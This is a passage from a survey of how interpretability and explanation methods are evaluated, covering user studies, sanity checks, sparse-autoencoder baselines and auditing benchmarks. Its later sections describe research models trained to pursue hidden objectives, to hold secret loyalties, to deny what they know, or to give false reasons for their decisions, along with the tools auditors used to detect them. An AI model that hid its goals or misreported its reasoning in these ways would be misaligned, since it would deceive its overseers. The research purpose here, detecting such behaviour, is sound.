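These studies could not show whether participants failed because the explanations were wrong or because they were hard to use. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by setting how correct the explanations were. They drew jagged curves, hid a peak or a valley in each, and told 200 participants that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. The hidden feature determined the class. A heat map marked the feature's position, but for most participants the researchers shifted the map sideways so that it covered only part of the feature. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants classified 20 more without feedback.

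| Share of the heat map on the true feature | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Simulation therefore separated fully correct explanations from poor ones, but it could not separate explanations that were 70% correct from those that were 55% correct, probably because people's accuracy was already close to chance with the 70% explanations. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with about 50 people in each group. Competing explanation methods may well differ by no more than those 15 percentage points, so a study of this size could fail to rank them.

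More than half of the participants scored below 80% accuracy even with a perfect heat map. Of the 23 who reached 80%, only 12 could name the rule; nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words. Others may have learned to use the highlighted region without working out what the AI did with it, in which case their good predictions overstate their understanding.

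Participants' ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heat map was fully correct, but mostly near zero when it wasn't. With the two worst heat maps, 40% and 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% for the perfect one. Users who don't know whether an explanation is correct therefore can't rely on feeling that they understand it.

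### Doing a real task better

None of this makes human studies dispensable, because people's performance on a real task is still the direct measure of whether an explanation is useful to them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this argument into a definition. If *B* is people's average score on a decision task with the explanation and *B*₀ their average score with the same information but no explanation, then

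value of the explanation = *B* − *B*₀

Guo and colleagues also prove that this value is zero for an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the model's prediction. An explanation method works only from those two things, so it can't add information about the right decision. It can help only people who don't fully use the information they have. Before running a study, researchers can therefore estimate the most an explanation could add by taking what an ideal reasoner would gain from the input and subtracting the part of that gain people already achieve without explanations.

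They applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people's own judgments captured, so a null result was predictable from the task. In the other, people were given AI predictions to help them spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, they achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13).

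However, highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (interval 3 to 10). Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely, or makes the AI's advice look better founded, which helps people who are poor at the task. The random highlights had value by Guo and colleagues' definition because they helped, but they were no more faithful than Jacovi and Goldberg's invented heat maps.

People can also score higher by following the AI's advice more often, without judging it any better. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision experiment, people judged 46% of the plates correctly on their own, 68% with the AI's advice and 74% with advice and explanations. Agreeing with the AI every time would have given a score of about 75%, so the rise from 68% to 74% doesn't show that explanations helped people judge the advice. The results for wrong advice are more informative. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance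 in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a way to separate these effects by revealing the AI's prediction and its explanation at different stages of one decision. It also recommends measuring how well people recover from the AI's errors, instead of relying only on measures of confidence and trust.

Model developers are another audience for explanations. Im and colleagues asked people with machine-learning experience to choose which of two image classifiers was more likely to be right and to predict whether a blur would change a classifier's output. Some participants saw heat maps made with SmoothGrad or GradCAM, and others saw an "oracle" map that the researchers designed to point to the right answer. No kind of map significantly improved accuracy on either task.

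Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect very small improvements, but it could have been too small to detect large ones too. On the first task, accuracy was 67.8% without explanations and 75.6% with the oracle map throughout, each with a margin of 9 to 10 points. The true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 20 points. Margins this wide suggest only about six people in each group. Participants' written comments about the models were also mixed. People with the oracle map more often noticed that one classifier misclassified cars as buses or trains (42% against 17%). On the blurring task, 83% of those without explanations noticed that the classifier never changed its prediction for images in which it had found no bus or train, compared with 13% of those who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps.

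Pooling many experiments reduces the problem of small samples. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI support did better than people alone, but whether the AI supplied an explanation made no significant difference. That comparison is indirect, because experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks and participants. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared explained advice with advice alone, using data from 7,706 participants. Explanations added a small gain on average, and no type of explanation stood out as better. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller. The newer evidence broadly confirms the earlier disappointing results,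 but it does not rule out that particular explanations help on particular tasks.

### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the participants with a model. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains a model, called an agent, to do the participants' task from the same inputs and explanations. In one task, the agent predicted whether raising a certain feature would raise another model's output. After 100 training examples, it was right 99% of the time with LIME and 57% to 58% of the time with two other methods or no explanation. People were right 69% of the time with LIME and 41% to 49% otherwise, so the agent's results correctly showed which method helped people.

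The agent's accuracy shows that an explanation contains useful information, but not that people can extract it. The paper therefore recommends using agents to choose which explanations to test on people, and warns that small differences between agents may not hold for people. A second comparison in the paper is less convincing. The paper reports that agents, like Hase and Bansal's participants, predicted a model's output best with LIME. But the agents saw an explanation of the same case they had to predict. Hase and Bansal had avoided this in the corresponding test because LIME's explanations can reveal the output.

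Language models are poor substitutes for people in these tests, although they need no training for the role and researchers already use them to judge feature labels. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, but people's by only 2. When a language model and a person answered the same question, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

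Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can often predict a classifier's outputs without an explanation. They tested the models on samples where a text classifier was right half the time. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the models scored above 70% on several datasets. Always giving the true answer would score 50%, so the models must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because some texts mislead both. Adding explanations changed few predictions. For a classifier of professions, one explanation linked "dentist" to "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another presented "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Both led to the same average score of 71.2%.

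An obvious remedy is to rename the classes "Class 0", "Class 1" and so on, so that a language model has to learn what each one means from the explanations. With the classes renamed, Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation that gives the real name of each predicted class, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. It beat every genuine method of the same type, although it reveals nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including an empty explanation like this in every such test, along with more cases that the classifier gets wrong.

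This risk remains in current work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a trained agent's accuracy to estimate how useful explanations are to people, and also gives the agent explanations of the new inputs. The agent can therefore exploit any regular link between explanation and output, as in the bird example, even one a person would not notice.

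## Controls, baselines and matching claims to evidence

Poché and colleagues' empty explanation scored high, which exposed a flaw in the test. Researchers can apply the same idea to most indirect tests by running an interpretation method on a network that has learned nothing. If the results look as good as they did on the trained network, the original results are not evidence about what the trained network learned.

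### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two checks of this kind for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the heat maps for the same image before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels. The network memorised over 95% of its training examples but could only guess on new ones, so it had learned no real relation between images and labels. If a method draws the same map for a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses as for one trained on the real diagnoses, the map explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

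The plain gradient passed both checks, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so someone looking at the maps would have had little reason to doubt them. Whether Integrated Gradients passed depended on how the maps were compared. They still looked similar after scrambling if one ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost at once.

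Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a method can fail a sanity check because of the task. In a standard set of handwritten digits, each picture contains only a digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, in which case a faithful method should draw similar maps for both. They therefore built tasks in which the right maps would differ. In one, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a chosen group. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both objects for a random one. The evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backprop can depend on what a network has learned.

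This is a better defense of the method than of the maps. If Guided Backprop produces the same image of a digit for a trained network and a random one, that map is not evidence of what the trained network learned, however well the method works elsewhere.

A method can also pass for a bad reason. One common measure of similarity between two maps *A* and *B*, called SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

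where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a constant. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a method that returns fresh random noise every time has a covariance of zero. Its maps therefore count as almost completely dissimilar, which is the best possible result, although the method ignores the network. Gradients in deep networks are noisy too, which may be part of the reason why the plain gradient does so well.

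A faithful map, however, should keep some of its structure. While the lower layers are still intact, the network computes *g*(φ(*x*)), where φ is the intact layers and *g* the scrambled ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel whatever *g* is, so a faithful map gives it a score of zero both before and after the scrambling. Strong signals in φ also tend to stay important. By a formula that Binder and colleagues derive, if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, the weaker group will outweigh the stronger one under random weights in at most about 3% of cases.

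Binder and colleagues also compared the check with a deletion test on 1,000 photographs, in which they replaced high-scoring patches with blurred copies. Guided Backprop did badly on the check but clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on deletion. So did several versions of LRP, a method that some of these researchers had helped to invent. These results mean that the two tests measure different things. They don't establish that Guided Backprop is faithful, because deletion has its own flaws.

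They recommend using the check only to test whether an explanation changes with the model, not to rank the methods that pass. The check is most informative if the evaluator scrambles the whole network, keeps the signs of the scores and picks a task for which the correct maps should differ.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the activity of trained and randomised versions of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one randomised version, they redrew every weight at random, matching the mean and variance of the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and a third used the weights Pythia had before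 training. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that its activity had no consistent relation to the text.

Heap and colleagues had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, then scored the labels by fuzzing. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider for the smallest models.

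This is probably because a random network transforms each token consistently, so its activity still reveals which token it received. In one untrained network, an SAE feature fired on the word "papers", so a label naming that word is correct. Fuzzing therefore measures how well a label fits a feature, but a good fit is not evidence that the network learned anything.

Heap and colleagues could tell the networks apart by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token *t*, the spread is the entropy

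H = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

which is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers. High entropy is not a sign of quality by itself, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. But in the largest model, features that had both high entropy and well-fitting labels appeared only in the trained version, so the two measures together revealed a difference that the label score had missed.

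### Freezing parts of the SAE

Instead of scrambling the language model, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted what the SAE itself could learn. They trained three versions with a handicap in either the decoder, which stores the features' directions, or the encoder, which determines when features fire:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
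- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one).
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

The table gives averages over three seeds for the BatchTopK design with about 74,000 features, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures reconstruction, and a perfect copy scores 1. Sparse probing uses a single feature, and guessing scores 0.5.

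| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The average label score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each score, and no single baseline comes close on every score. Across 30 comparisons, covering two SAE designs and three layers from two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on sparse probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20.

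None of the baselines is fully random. Label scores and sparse probing ignore the decoder, so freezing it is only a mild handicap on those tests. Freezing the encoder is a greater handicap, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had label scores above 0.7. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal. Its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a learned part 0.6 times a direction's length, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, a random direction in this model's activity typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. Still, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which caps the learned part at 0.31, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.681.

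The RAVEL comparison on the other two layers provides little evidence, because every SAE scored close to 0.5. An edit with no effect would also score about 0.5, with 0 for changing the target and 1 for leaving everything else alone. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B had failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design.

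Despite these objections, a raw score still greatly overstates how much an SAE has learned. In the table, the trained SAE's probing score is 0.221 above chance, and the frozen decoder achieves 0.192 of that, or 87%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three baselines on the same data and report the gap for each score separately.

### Simple competitors and repeated runs

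Beating a random baseline shows that a method captures some information. To show that it is worth using, researchers must also compare it with the simplest alternative that does the same job. Korznikov and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which simpler approaches outperformed SAEs on practical tasks. For heat maps, one simple alternative is an edge detector. In tests of auditing tools, the alternative is an auditor who sees only the model's outputs. The alternative needs the same data and as much tuning as the new method, or the comparison mostly measures the difference in effort spent on them.

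A single run of each method is rarely enough, as the noise thresholds for SAE scores showed. Repeated runs are just as important for a claim that two methods are equally good. In the table, the trained SAE scores 0.029 higher than the frozen decoder on sparse probing. This difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the two are equal. With three seeds each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.08, so the trained SAE could be slightly worse or considerably better.

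### When agreement counts

Agreement between interpretation methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose that two methods each pick the most important of ten features correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine features, both are right in 49% of cases and both pick the same wrong feature in 1%, so an answer they share is right 98% of the time. If they always make the same errors, a shared answer is right only 70% of the time, and the second method adds no evidence.

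Heat-map methods often make the same errors because their calculations overlap. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, for certain networks, one version of LRP and one version of another method, DeepLift, give exactly the same scores as multiplying the gradient by the input. For those networks, agreement among the three methods counts as only one piece of evidence. Any method that multiplies by the input also gives a black background a score of zero, however the network uses it. Comparing the methods on a scrambled network as well can help detect such effects. If they agree there as often as on the trained network, their agreement probably comes from the images or the architecture.

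Similar tests can share errors too, so an evaluator learns more from two tests with different weaknesses. A map of random noise does extremely well on the randomisation check but should do no better than chance in a deletion test. An edge detector may do well in a deletion test, because outlines often matter to a classifier, but it fails the randomisation check because its maps don't depend on the classifier's weights. Using both tests would rule out both methods. If the two tests give conflicting results for a method, as they do for Guided Backprop, it is better to report both results than to average them, which would hide the conflict.

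### Predictions that can fail

Controls are of little use if the researcher would have accepted any result. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relies too much on intuition and striking pictures, and that researchers often don't state a hypothesis or what they would expect to see if it were false. In an example they borrow, a neuron responds to images of random static, but a method that computes its ideal input might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like those images. They also warn that people can pick the pictures that suit them and read their own expectations into the rest.

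Writing the prediction down before the test makes this harder. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a prediction with a hypothetical case. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and one neuron is active whenever it does so. In the training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, or it might detect men, which would not.

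To test whether the neuron detects doctors or men, the researcher needs sentences unlike those in the training data. If it detects doctors, it should be active for "The doctor finished her shift" and inactive for "The nurse finished his shift". If it detects men, the pattern should be the reverse. Before running the test, the researcher would decide how many sentences to use and what level of activation counts as active. If the neuron were active for both kinds of sentence, or for neither, both explanations would be wrong.

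A test of a falsifiable, quantitative hypothesis can still be weak. A low reconstruction error, for example, mainly shows that an SAE's training worked. Researchers who invent a method and a score for it together may choose, even unintentionally, a score on which the method does well. Hand-picked examples show how a method works at its best, but users depend on how it usually works. A harder test is a practical task in which failure would be obvious, such as using an explanation to remove an unwanted behaviour without damaging the model's other abilities.

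Lee and colleagues propose three standards for claims about how a model works. A claim should be *falsifiable*, meaning a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be *reproducible*, meaning researchers find the same mechanism in new runs and on unfamiliar inputs. It should also be *predictive*, meaning researchers can use it to anticipate how the model will behave in untested conditions. Barez and colleagues list the paper among several recent calls for stricter standards.

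Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three of their criteria. They rate SAEs as failing on reproducibility and probes as passing, and give both a "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are hard to use, because falsifiability is a property of claims more than of methods. The same SAE may lead to a claim that is easy to test, such as "this SAE feature fires on French text", and one that is not, such as "this SAE has found the model's concepts". Lee and colleagues also expect the themes that recur across robust explanations to be faithful, but shared errors recur too, and Guided Backprop's maps were robust because they barely depended on the weights.

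### What common conclusions require

Researchers whose evidence is too weak for their claim can often keep the result and narrow the claim. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to make each of five common conclusions reasonable, though that evidence would not prove them.

| Conclusion | Least evidence | Wording if that evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "This feature matters" | Removing it changes the output more than removing random features does, with at least two kinds of replacement. To claim that a feature does *not* matter, the researcher must also remove it together with possible substitutes. | "Blurring this region lowered the classifier's confidence by 30 points on these images." |
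| "The model learned this SAE feature" | The feature does better than features from frozen SAEs and from SAEs trained on a scrambled model, over several seeds, and editing it changes the model's behaviour as predicted. | "This label predicts when the feature fires." |
| "This circuit is the mechanism" | The circuit reproduces the model's answers, including its mistakes, on new prompts and with more than one kind of replacement. It beats random circuits of the same size, a search finds no equally good rival, and predictions made in advance about interventions come true. | "With signals from other prompts replacing the rest of the model, this circuit chose the same name as the full model on 95% of prompts." |
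| "Method A beats method B" | Both methods beat a random baseline, and A's lead is larger than the variation between seeds. A also leads on a second test with different weaknesses, and the researcher chose both tests beforehand. | "A scored higher than B on deletion with grey replacement, for this network." |
| "This tool can audit models" | Auditors who don't know the answers find planted problems more often with the tool than with the model's outputs alone, in the same amount of time, and raise few false alarms on sound models. | "The tool pointed to these cases, and we confirmed them by other means." |

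## Checking explanations against known answers

Someone who plants a problem in a model knows what an auditor should find, and can mark the auditor's report right or wrong. Researchers can also get known answers by explaining a model whose mechanism they can read or have built themselves, by training a chosen behaviour into an ordinary language model, or by editing a model's prompts and measuring what changes. The closer the model is to one that people use, the less of its mechanism the known answer covers. Researchers can read the whole mechanism of a logistic regression, whereas a prompt edit can show that a word mattered but not how the network used it.

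### Models simple enough to read

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability *P*. Undoing the last step recovers the sum:

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) take each term *wᵢxᵢ*, the feature's weight times its value, as the true importance of feature *i* for that input. If two features both have weight 0.422 and the input is (1, 0), the answer key is (0.422, 0). The researchers derive a similar key for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as separate pieces of evidence.

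On 20 datasets, they compared this key with the explanations from LIME, SHAP and permutation importance. Permutation importance replaces a feature's values with values from other rows of the data and averages the change in the model's output. For logistic regression, the average rank correlation with the key was only 0.50 for LIME, 0.40 for SHAP and 0.55 for permutation importance. For naive Bayes, the averages were 0.55 for LIME, 0.40 for SHAP and 0.63 for permutation importance. On one insurance dataset, SHAP's correlation was −0.30. Rescaling the features to between 0 and 1 instead of standardising them cut LIME's average for logistic regression from 0.50 to 0.15, although the classifiers predicted about as well as before.

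The key behind these results depends on the convention used to set each feature's zero point. Suppose a model gives age a weight of 0.1 per year, so that age contributes 5 for a 50-year-old. If the modeller counts age from 40 instead of from birth and adjusts *w*₀ to compensate, every prediction stays the same, but age now contributes 1. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues call their decomposition the only one the model uses, but this is true only once someone has fixed the zero point of every feature. SHAP and permutation importance both measure a feature from its average, so they can disagree with the key without misdescribing the model.

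The researchers were surprised that permutation importance beat SHAP, and had no explanation. In both classifiers, the log-odds are a sum with one term per feature. For such a sum, an exact SHAP value and a permutation score have the same size if they use the same reference data, because both equal the gap between the feature's term and that term's average. The difference between 0.40 and 0.55 must therefore come from the calculation, perhaps from SHAP's sampling or its reference data, rather than from what the two methods are meant to measure. A method can fail the test because of its implementation.

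Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues accept that passing the test proves little about harder cases, and they offer it as a way to reject weak methods early. Akhavan Rahnama later added that these methods were designed for black boxes, and that each new class of readable model needs its own definition of the correct explanation. Neither classifier contains interactions, so a method could match the answer key perfectly and still mishandle the earlier three-feature model, in which x1 and x2 can each produce the output alone.

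Taking the answer key from the data instead of the model allows tests on more complex networks, but it brings back the blame problem. Akhavan Rahnama shows this with a network trained on artificial clusters of points. In the key, one feature is irrelevant to a certain cluster, but the network's nearest decision boundary depends on that feature, so an explanation that described the network correctly would get a lower score.

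### Networks built around a chosen circuit

Researchers who test circuit-finding methods often check the results against circuits that other people found by hand. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire did this with the Greater-Than task in GPT-2. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt. Goodfire's method, which imitates part of the network with sparse features, also found features that promote large numbers. But the feature that most influenced one of the answers promoted numbers with no clear dependence on the year in the prompt, and could promote 62 when that year was 90. The method may have misrepresented the network, the earlier account may be incomplete, or the features may look different because Goodfire selected them using a single prompt. Comparison with the hand-found circuit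 can't show which explanation is correct, because nobody knows whether that circuit is right.

The alternative is to start from the circuit. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer that is certain to carry it out, but most of the resulting weights are zero, which makes the network unlike any trained one. For *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues trained more natural networks to follow such programs. They assigned each step of the program to a component of the network and then trained for three things at once:

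- The network has to give the right answers.
- When the researchers replace the value of one step with its value from another input, in both the program and the network, the two outputs have to agree.
- When they make the same kind of replacement in a component with no assigned step, the output must not change.

An earlier version of the procedure lacked the last requirement, and components outside the intended circuit affected the answers. With that requirement in place, the researchers produced 86 small transformers, 85 from compiled programs and one from a simplified account of indirect object identification.

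They ran five search methods on 16 of these models and measured how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC did clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004) than Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the components. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits found by hand, had not established which of the two was better. EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly.

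Some of this ranking may reflect how the researchers made the models. They trained the networks until they passed every replacement test on the validation data, and found that the gradients had become very small. That could handicap plain EAP and Subnetwork Probing, which both rely on gradients, in which case their rankings would be weak evidence of how they perform on ordinary models.

The known circuit is also the right answer only for some tests. Replacing the activations of components outside it with resampled or mean values had no effect, but replacing them with zero did, because the training allows those components to contribute a constant. The results for Miller and colleagues' compiled program depended on the replacement in the same way.

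Each model in the benchmark does one small job, while a language model uses the same components for many. Gupta and colleagues left out SAEs because their models have too few features for a meaningful test. They treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, arguing that a method that can't recover a circuit here won't give faithful results on a large model.

### Auditing games

To get closer to realistic models, researchers take an existing language model and train a behaviour into it. They call the result a *model organism*, by analogy with fruit flies and mice in biology. In an *auditing game*, a person or an AI agent who doesn't know the planted behaviour tries to find it, and the researchers measure how much an interpretability tool helps.

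Interpretation tools have done well in several of these games. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, getting high scores from the reward models that rate answers during training. Teams of auditors identified the objective, partly by inspecting SAE features. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity, to study models trained for the word game Taboo. These models give clues to a secret word without saying it, and the oracle revealed both the game and the word.

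Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, report the largest advantage. They compared 33 model organisms, some their own and some made by other researchers, with the models they were finetuned from. For each pair, they averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens of unrelated web text, translated that difference into words, and added it to the model's activity to see what the model would write. An agent with these results and five exchanges with the models identified at least the broad topic of the training for 91% of the organisms and got most of the details right for 30%. The figures were 39% and 1% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with 50 exchanges.

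In other games, methods that don't examine the model's internals do better. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being tested. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The most effective techniques wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret.

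### What internal access can add

If questioning alone can reveal a model's secret, an auditor who succeeds with an interpretability tool might have succeeded without it, so the apparent gain may not come from looking inside the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the *elicitation confounder* in *Pando*. Minder and colleagues saw an example in their Taboo models, which openly described the game, so agents that could only chat with them did very well.

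Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much internal access can improve predictions of a model's answers. Their ideal predictor has a record of the model's answers, any explanation the model has given, and a new input. A tool can raise this predictor's accuracy only if its output contains information about the new answer that the other three do not, so a tool that only repeats what the model has already said gives no increase. The increase is at most the square root of half the extra information, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For example, 0.02 extra nats can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

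The limit applies to the best possible predictor, and real auditors do worse. A tool can help them by drawing attention to information they already had, as explanations can in Guo and colleagues' framework. It can also distract them and lower their accuracy. Measured uplift therefore doesn't prove that a tool has extracted anything new, even if the comparison auditor saw the same record.

### Pando

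To control what questioning can reveal, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input describes a case by ten named fields. The scenarios include deciding whether to buy a car, choose a film or violate a safety policy. The rule is a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. For example, a three-field tree might use the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk.

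The researchers trained a third of the models to give the true reason after each answer and a third to give a false reason that cites only fields outside the rule. They did not train the rest to explain their answers. For each combination of scenario, number of fields and type of explanation, they trained 20 models, each with a new tree.

An agent then receives ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, one more source of information about the same ten cases. One language model infers a rule from this material, and another applies the rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that the pair predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models in each column. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two percentage points either side of each average.

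| Added to the ten examples | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP (a refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
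| No agent: a vote among decision trees that fit the examples | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best, and RelP came 2.4 points behind. The gradient methods still beat the examples-only agent, but an auditor would have had no reason to use them. When explanations were missing or false, agents using the gradient methods did best, gaining roughly 3 to 5 points. The other internal tools gave no reliable benefit in any column. The *logit lens*, which translates internal activity directly into the words it makes more likely, stayed within a point of the examples-only agent throughout.

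The last row of the table weakens the case for even these gains. It shows the results of a simple program that samples decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. The program uses no information from inside the model, but it is built on the correct assumption that the rule is a decision tree. It nearly equals RelP when explanations are false (78.5% against 78.7%) and beats the plain gradient in two of the three columns. Better use of the ten examples could therefore have given part of the gradient methods' uplift.

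RelP has a clearer advantage at finding which fields the rule uses. Zhong and colleagues scored this by F1, which is 100% if the agent names all the right fields and no others. With no explanation training, RelP reached 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the voting program and 61.6% for the examples-only agent. So the gradient contained information that the agents could not get from the examples. RelP's advantage in prediction accuracy was smaller, because a correct prediction also requires the thresholds. With four fields, a tree has 15 decision points, and ten examples provide little information about most of them. On these trees, RelP led the examples-only agent by 22.7 points in F1 but by less than 4 points in accuracy.

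To see why the other tools failed, the researchers analysed the scores each tool gave to five of the fields in 80 of the car-buying models. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. The figure was 19% for the plain gradient and at most 2.3% for the logit lens and SAE features. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, so "horsepower" might score high in every model, whether or not the model used it. A readout can therefore show accurately that a network represents horsepower without showing whether horsepower affects the decision.

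Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these results. Over 78 experiments, it gained one to two points of accuracy over RelP, mostly within the margin of error, and found no new kind of signal. The tests cover only one small model, and the agents could not choose which inputs to query. But the conditions were otherwise easy, with neatly labelled fields and a simple rule, so the failures are more informative than the successes.

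### Measuring the effect of changing a prompt

Planted behaviours may differ from those that models pick up in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* introduces a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds unplanned behaviours and establishes by experiment what in the prompt affects them. It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
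2. *Screen.* A second language model reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviours and writes a yes-or-no question that detects each one. The question stays fixed from then on.
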